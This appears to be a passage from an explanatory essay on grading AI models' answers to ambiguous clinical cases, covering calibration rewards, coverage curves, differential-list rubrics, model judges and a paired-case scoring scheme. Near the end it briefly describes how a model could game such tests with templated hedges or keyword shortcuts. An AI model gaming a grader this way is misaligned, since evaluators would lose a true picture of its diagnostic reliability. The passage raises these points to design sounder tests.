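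Developers can use the same idea in training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain that rewarding models only for right or wrong answers does not discourage guessing and often makes calibration worse. They had models state their confidence with each answer, and combined the right-or-wrong reward with a Brier score for that confidence. They report that both calibration and accuracy improved.

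Suppose the trainer gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.20 on average if it claims certainty and 0.36 if it states 60%. This reward encourages the model to state its confidence accurately, but it also encourages it to answer rather than abstain. Even a diagnosis with a 10% chance of being right earns slightly more than zero on average if the model states 10%, so someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough to act on.

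### Error against coverage

A tester can show the effect of that decision by plotting the error rate against coverage, the share of cases in which the model commits to an answer. The tester sets a minimum confidence, counts every answer below it as withheld, and calculates the error rate among the rest. Repeating this with different minimums produces a curve. If the model's confidence is informative, the error rate falls as coverage falls.

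The invented model in the earlier calibration example answered 160 clear cases and 40 ambiguous ones. The table shows three points on its curve, with two extra columns.

| Minimum confidence to commit | Coverage | Wrong when committing | Clear cases withheld | Ambiguous cases committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 70% | 90% | 15.0% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 60% | 7.5% | 35% | 40% |

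With a penalty of 4 points for each error, the model would earn 25 points in total if it always committed to a diagnosis, 45 with the 70% minimum and 75 with the 90% minimum. The 90% minimum scores highest, but the model then gives no diagnosis for more than a third of the patients whose diagnosis is clear.

The curve alone would not show that. Suppose another model commits in 120 clear cases, gets nine wrong, and withholds on the other 40 clear cases and all 40 ambiguous ones. Its coverage is also 60% and its error rate is also 7.5%, so it sits at the same point as the first model. But it needlessly withholds in 25% of the clear cases, compared with 35% for the first model. It also never commits in an ambiguous case, while the first model committed in 16 and was right in half of them by luck. A report on withholding therefore needs the rate of needless withholding on clear cases next to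 the curve, and preferably the rate of commitment on ambiguous cases too.

Drawing the whole curve requires a confidence score for every answer. When a model only writes prose, the tester gets one point, and the model's instructions determine where it falls. The tester can get more points by changing the stated confidence target and running the test again, but this is slow.

### Published rubrics for differential lists

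Most of these rules assume that the model picks from fixed options. When the model writes its own list, a grader has to decide whether terms such as "manic depression" and "bipolar disorder" match, and whether the list leaves out anything important. Researchers have written several rubrics for these decisions.

In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) used a grading method that checks for dangerous omissions. For each of 100 eye cases, the model gave one main diagnosis, four alternatives and five management steps. The grader rated the alternatives as follows.

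| Rating | What the alternatives must include |
|---|---|
| Complete | All critical alternatives, with no "must-not-miss" diagnosis absent |
| Partial | Some critical alternatives, but at least one important or must-not-miss diagnosis is absent |
| Incomplete | Fewer than half of the critical alternatives, mostly irrelevant ones, or no must-not-miss diagnosis |

A must-not-miss diagnosis is one that could cause serious harm if a doctor overlooked it. This feature suits the depression case because leaving out bipolar disorder could lead to harmful treatment, while leaving out body dysmorphic disorder would not. The list's fixed length also stops a model from earning credit by listing everything.

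The ratings also measure whether the list of diagnoses is complete, which accuracy does not. Grok 4 named the correct main diagnosis in 90% of cases, but its list was complete in 24%. GPT-5.2 Pro named the correct main diagnosis in 94% of cases and gave a complete list in 72%.

The rubric for the main diagnosis suits ambiguous cases less well. It counts a diagnosis as wrong if it is missing or too broad, such as "uveitis" (eye inflammation) for a specific type of uveitis. A model that declined to rank depression above bipolar disorder would therefore fail, and so might one that answered "unspecified mood disorder", which is the best label under DSM-5-TR. This problem doesn't arise with the eye cases, because each leads to a single diagnosis.

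*DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that read medical images as well as text, scores a list of four diagnoses from 0 to 3 against a reference set. The grader labels each diagnosis as exact, acceptable or unmatched, and may not accept one just because it is "generically clinically plausible". A list can include the final diagnosis and still get only 2 if its coverage or ranking is weak. Padding the list therefore doesn't help, but the score depends heavily on the reference set. If the writer of the depression case forgot to include bipolar II disorder, a model that listed it would get no credit for it.

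*ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 7,079 Chinese and English hospital cases. It uses a language model to judge how well each differential list covers other clinically significant conditions, and reports the result as a percentage. On the English cases, MedGemma scored highest of any model at 62.8, and GPT-5-mini scored 61.7. A medical student who answered a sample of 100 cases scored 82.8.

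Differences of a point or two on such a scale probably mean little. Hou and colleagues repeated the test with a different language model playing the patient and the examiner, roles that only pass on information from the record. Qwen-turbo's score for its lists on the Chinese cases rose from 38.7 to 53.5. The average over all tasks moved much less, so the researchers describe the benchmark as stable, but someone comparing models on differential lists alone could reach a different conclusion after the change.

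### How well model judges agree with doctors

Paying doctors to grade answers is expensive, so language models now do much of this grading. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that agreement between model judges and people ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks, such as extracting facts from records, but only from 0.47 to 0.71 for diagnosis and safety. Physicians agreed with each other at 0.57 to 0.73 on those harder tasks, so some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the questions and would remain with any judge.

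Buckley and colleagues compared three leading models with physicians on five sets of cases, using the physicians' own rubrics. The table shows how often the best model agreed with the physicians and how often the physicians agreed with one another.

| Cases | Best model judge | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| *NEJM* case conferences | 87% (GPT-5) | 92% |
| *NEJM* Healer | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 77% |
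| Emergency department | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 88% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 67% |
| Grey Matters management cases | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 95% |

The best judge came close to the physicians on most sets and beat them on three, but no single model did so on every set. On the landmark cases, which have a 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. A researcher who chose Claude because it did well on the emergency cases would have got unreliable grades on the landmark cases. A fixed correction wouldn't help, because Claude was the harshest of the three on the case conferences but more lenient than the physicians on the emergency cases.

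Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller open model on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points and matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians on three of the five sets. Putting scored examples in the prompt gave inconsistent results. A team that wants to grade replies to ambiguous cases could therefore start by having doctors score a few dozen.

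Judging a list seems to be harder than judging one diagnosis. When Misaghi and colleagues had two language models grade the same 1,500 replies, Cohen's kappa was 0.86 for whether the main diagnosis was correct but only 0.37 for whether the list was complete. Changing the judge can therefore change many of the completeness grades. Because both graders were language models, even the higher kappa doesn't show that doctors would agree.

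*Beyond the Individual* (2026) reported more encouraging results. It compared a model judge with licensed physicians on notes from patients' first consultations and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.86 on one of its two datasets. But correlation is a weaker standard than agreement, because a judge that marked every note two points too low would still correlate perfectly. Rankings need checking as well. In Hou and colleagues' data, GPT-4 and a panel of doctors both put DeepSeek-V3.2 first on the English cases, but they disagreed on the order of Apollo2-7B and MedGemma. GPT-4 gave them 8.3 and 5.3 out of 10, while the doctors gave them 6.6 and 7.8.

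High overall agreement with physicians can also be misleading. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five judges on 6,853 items that physicians had marked as "met" or "not met". Most items were met, so a judge that approved everything would have scored well. The researchers therefore separately measured how often each judge identified unmet items. For ambiguous cases, this means checking whether the judge detects when a reply fails to mention past mania. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge against physicians on each criterion separately, because a judge may agree with them on factual completeness but not on how a reply handles uncertainty.

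Model judges are most reliable on narrow questions. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), judges extracted the diagnoses from a reply, found a given diagnosis's position in the list and did two similar tasks. A single clinician checked the judges and found a precision of at least 0.95 and a recall of at least 0.96 on all four tasks. This suggests using the judge to identify which diagnoses the reply names and whether it includes a question about past mania, then using a fixed formula to calculate the score. Asking the judge for an overall mark out of 10 leaves much more room for error.

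### Telling a useful hedge from an empty one

Narrow questions can also distinguish a useful hedge from an empty one. A useful hedge names the diagnoses that are still possible, the fact that would decide between them, and the next step. The table shows the results of these checks for four replies.

| Reply | Candidates | Deciding fact | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mood problems are complex, so please consult a professional." | No | No | No |
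| "This could be major depression or bipolar disorder." | Yes | No | No |
| "This could be major depression or bipolar disorder, depending on whether there has ever been a manic episode." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "This could be major depression or bipolar disorder. Before anyone prescribes an antidepressant, ask the patient and a relative about any week of high mood, high energy and little sleep." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

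The advice to consult a professional doesn't count as a next step here, because it leaves out what the professional should find out. "See a psychiatrist for a full history of past mood episodes" would count. The last reply doesn't contain the word "mania", so the grader has to judge it by meaning rather than by keyword.

A tester can also quickly check whether a hedge is specific to the patient by showing a reader the hedge alone, along with five different cases, and asking which case it came from. The first reply in the table would fit any patient with a mood problem, while the last would fit only a few.

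A model could still learn to add a well-worded hedge to every answer. If the record already describes a full manic episode, advising the clinician to "ask about past mania" suggests that the model has not used the evidence. The same hedge should therefore earn points in the ambiguous case and lose points in the matching case where the record settles the diagnosis.

### A scoring scheme for a pair of cases

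The scheme below applies that principle to the depression case and a twin case whose record includes a full manic episode that no drug or illness explains. If you use only one pair, the bipolar twin is the better choice because a diagnosis of bipolar I disorder doesn't depend on the missing fifth depressive symptom. Each case is worth 4 points.

In the ambiguous case, the reply earns 1 point for each of these:

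- It names major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder as possible.
- It makes clear that neither is established.
- It identifies past mania as the deciding fact.
- It gives a specific way to find out.

The reply loses 1 point for each diagnosis it lists that the case rules out or gives no evidence for, such as persistent depressive disorder or body dysmorphic disorder, but its score can't go below zero. It loses no points for adding bipolar II disorder. A reply that commits to one diagnosis gets 0 for the case.

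In the resolved case, committing to bipolar I disorder earns 3 points, and citing the manic episode as the reason earns 1 more. A list that includes bipolar I disorder without committing to a diagnosis gets 1 point, and anything else gets 0.

The pair's score is the lower of the two case scores. The table shows the result for several models, most of which give the same reply both times.

| Model's behaviour | Ambiguous case | Resolved case | Pair |
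|---|---|---|---|
| Always "depression" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "bipolar I disorder" | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Always "cannot say" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "it could be any of the four options" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always "depression or bipolar disorder, neither established, ask about past mania" | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Lists both disorders as open, then commits and gives the reason | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Lists both and asks about past mania, then commits and gives the reason | 4 | 4 | 4 |

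Taking the lower of the two case scores puts the model that uses the evidence but doesn't ask clearly ahead of the model that always hedges. Averaging the scores would put them close together, at 3 and 2.5 points.

The patient's thoughts of death need attention in both cases. The scheme uses a separate pass or fail mark for whether the reply recommends that someone see the patient today. If this were added to the points, a model could make up for a dangerous omission with a well-worded differential.

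One weakness of the scheme is that its points are a matter of judgement. It penalises leaving out the deciding fact and leaving out a next step equally, and nobody has measured whether that matches the harm to patients. A team with good estimates of the harms could replace the points with losses like those in the decision analysis.

Taking the lower score also makes each pair's score unstable, since a single mistake can turn a 4 into a 0. A fair comparison needs many pairs and several runs of each. The two case scores should appear next to the pair score, because a low pair score doesn't show whether the model hedges too much or too little.

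A single pair of cases tests only whether the model shifts its answer in one direction, here toward bipolar disorder. A model that answers "bipolar" whenever the text mentions a hospital stay and hedges otherwise would get at least 3 points. Adding a twin with a fifth symptom, which resolves to depression, would catch some such shortcuts. Another version could add a hospital stay for a broken leg, which should not change the answer.

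Judging whether a reply "makes clear that neither is established" is harder than judging whether it names bipolar disorder, so doctors should score a sample of replies on each item, including many that fail. Outside experts should also check the reference answer blind, as they would for any other ambiguous case.

A developer who knows the scheme could train a model to fill in a template with two diagnoses, a missing fact and a question. Test writers can make this harder by keeping some cases private and varying what is missing. The points also don't measure calibration, because a model that is 81% sure of bipolar I disorder in the resolved case scores the same as one that is 99% sure.
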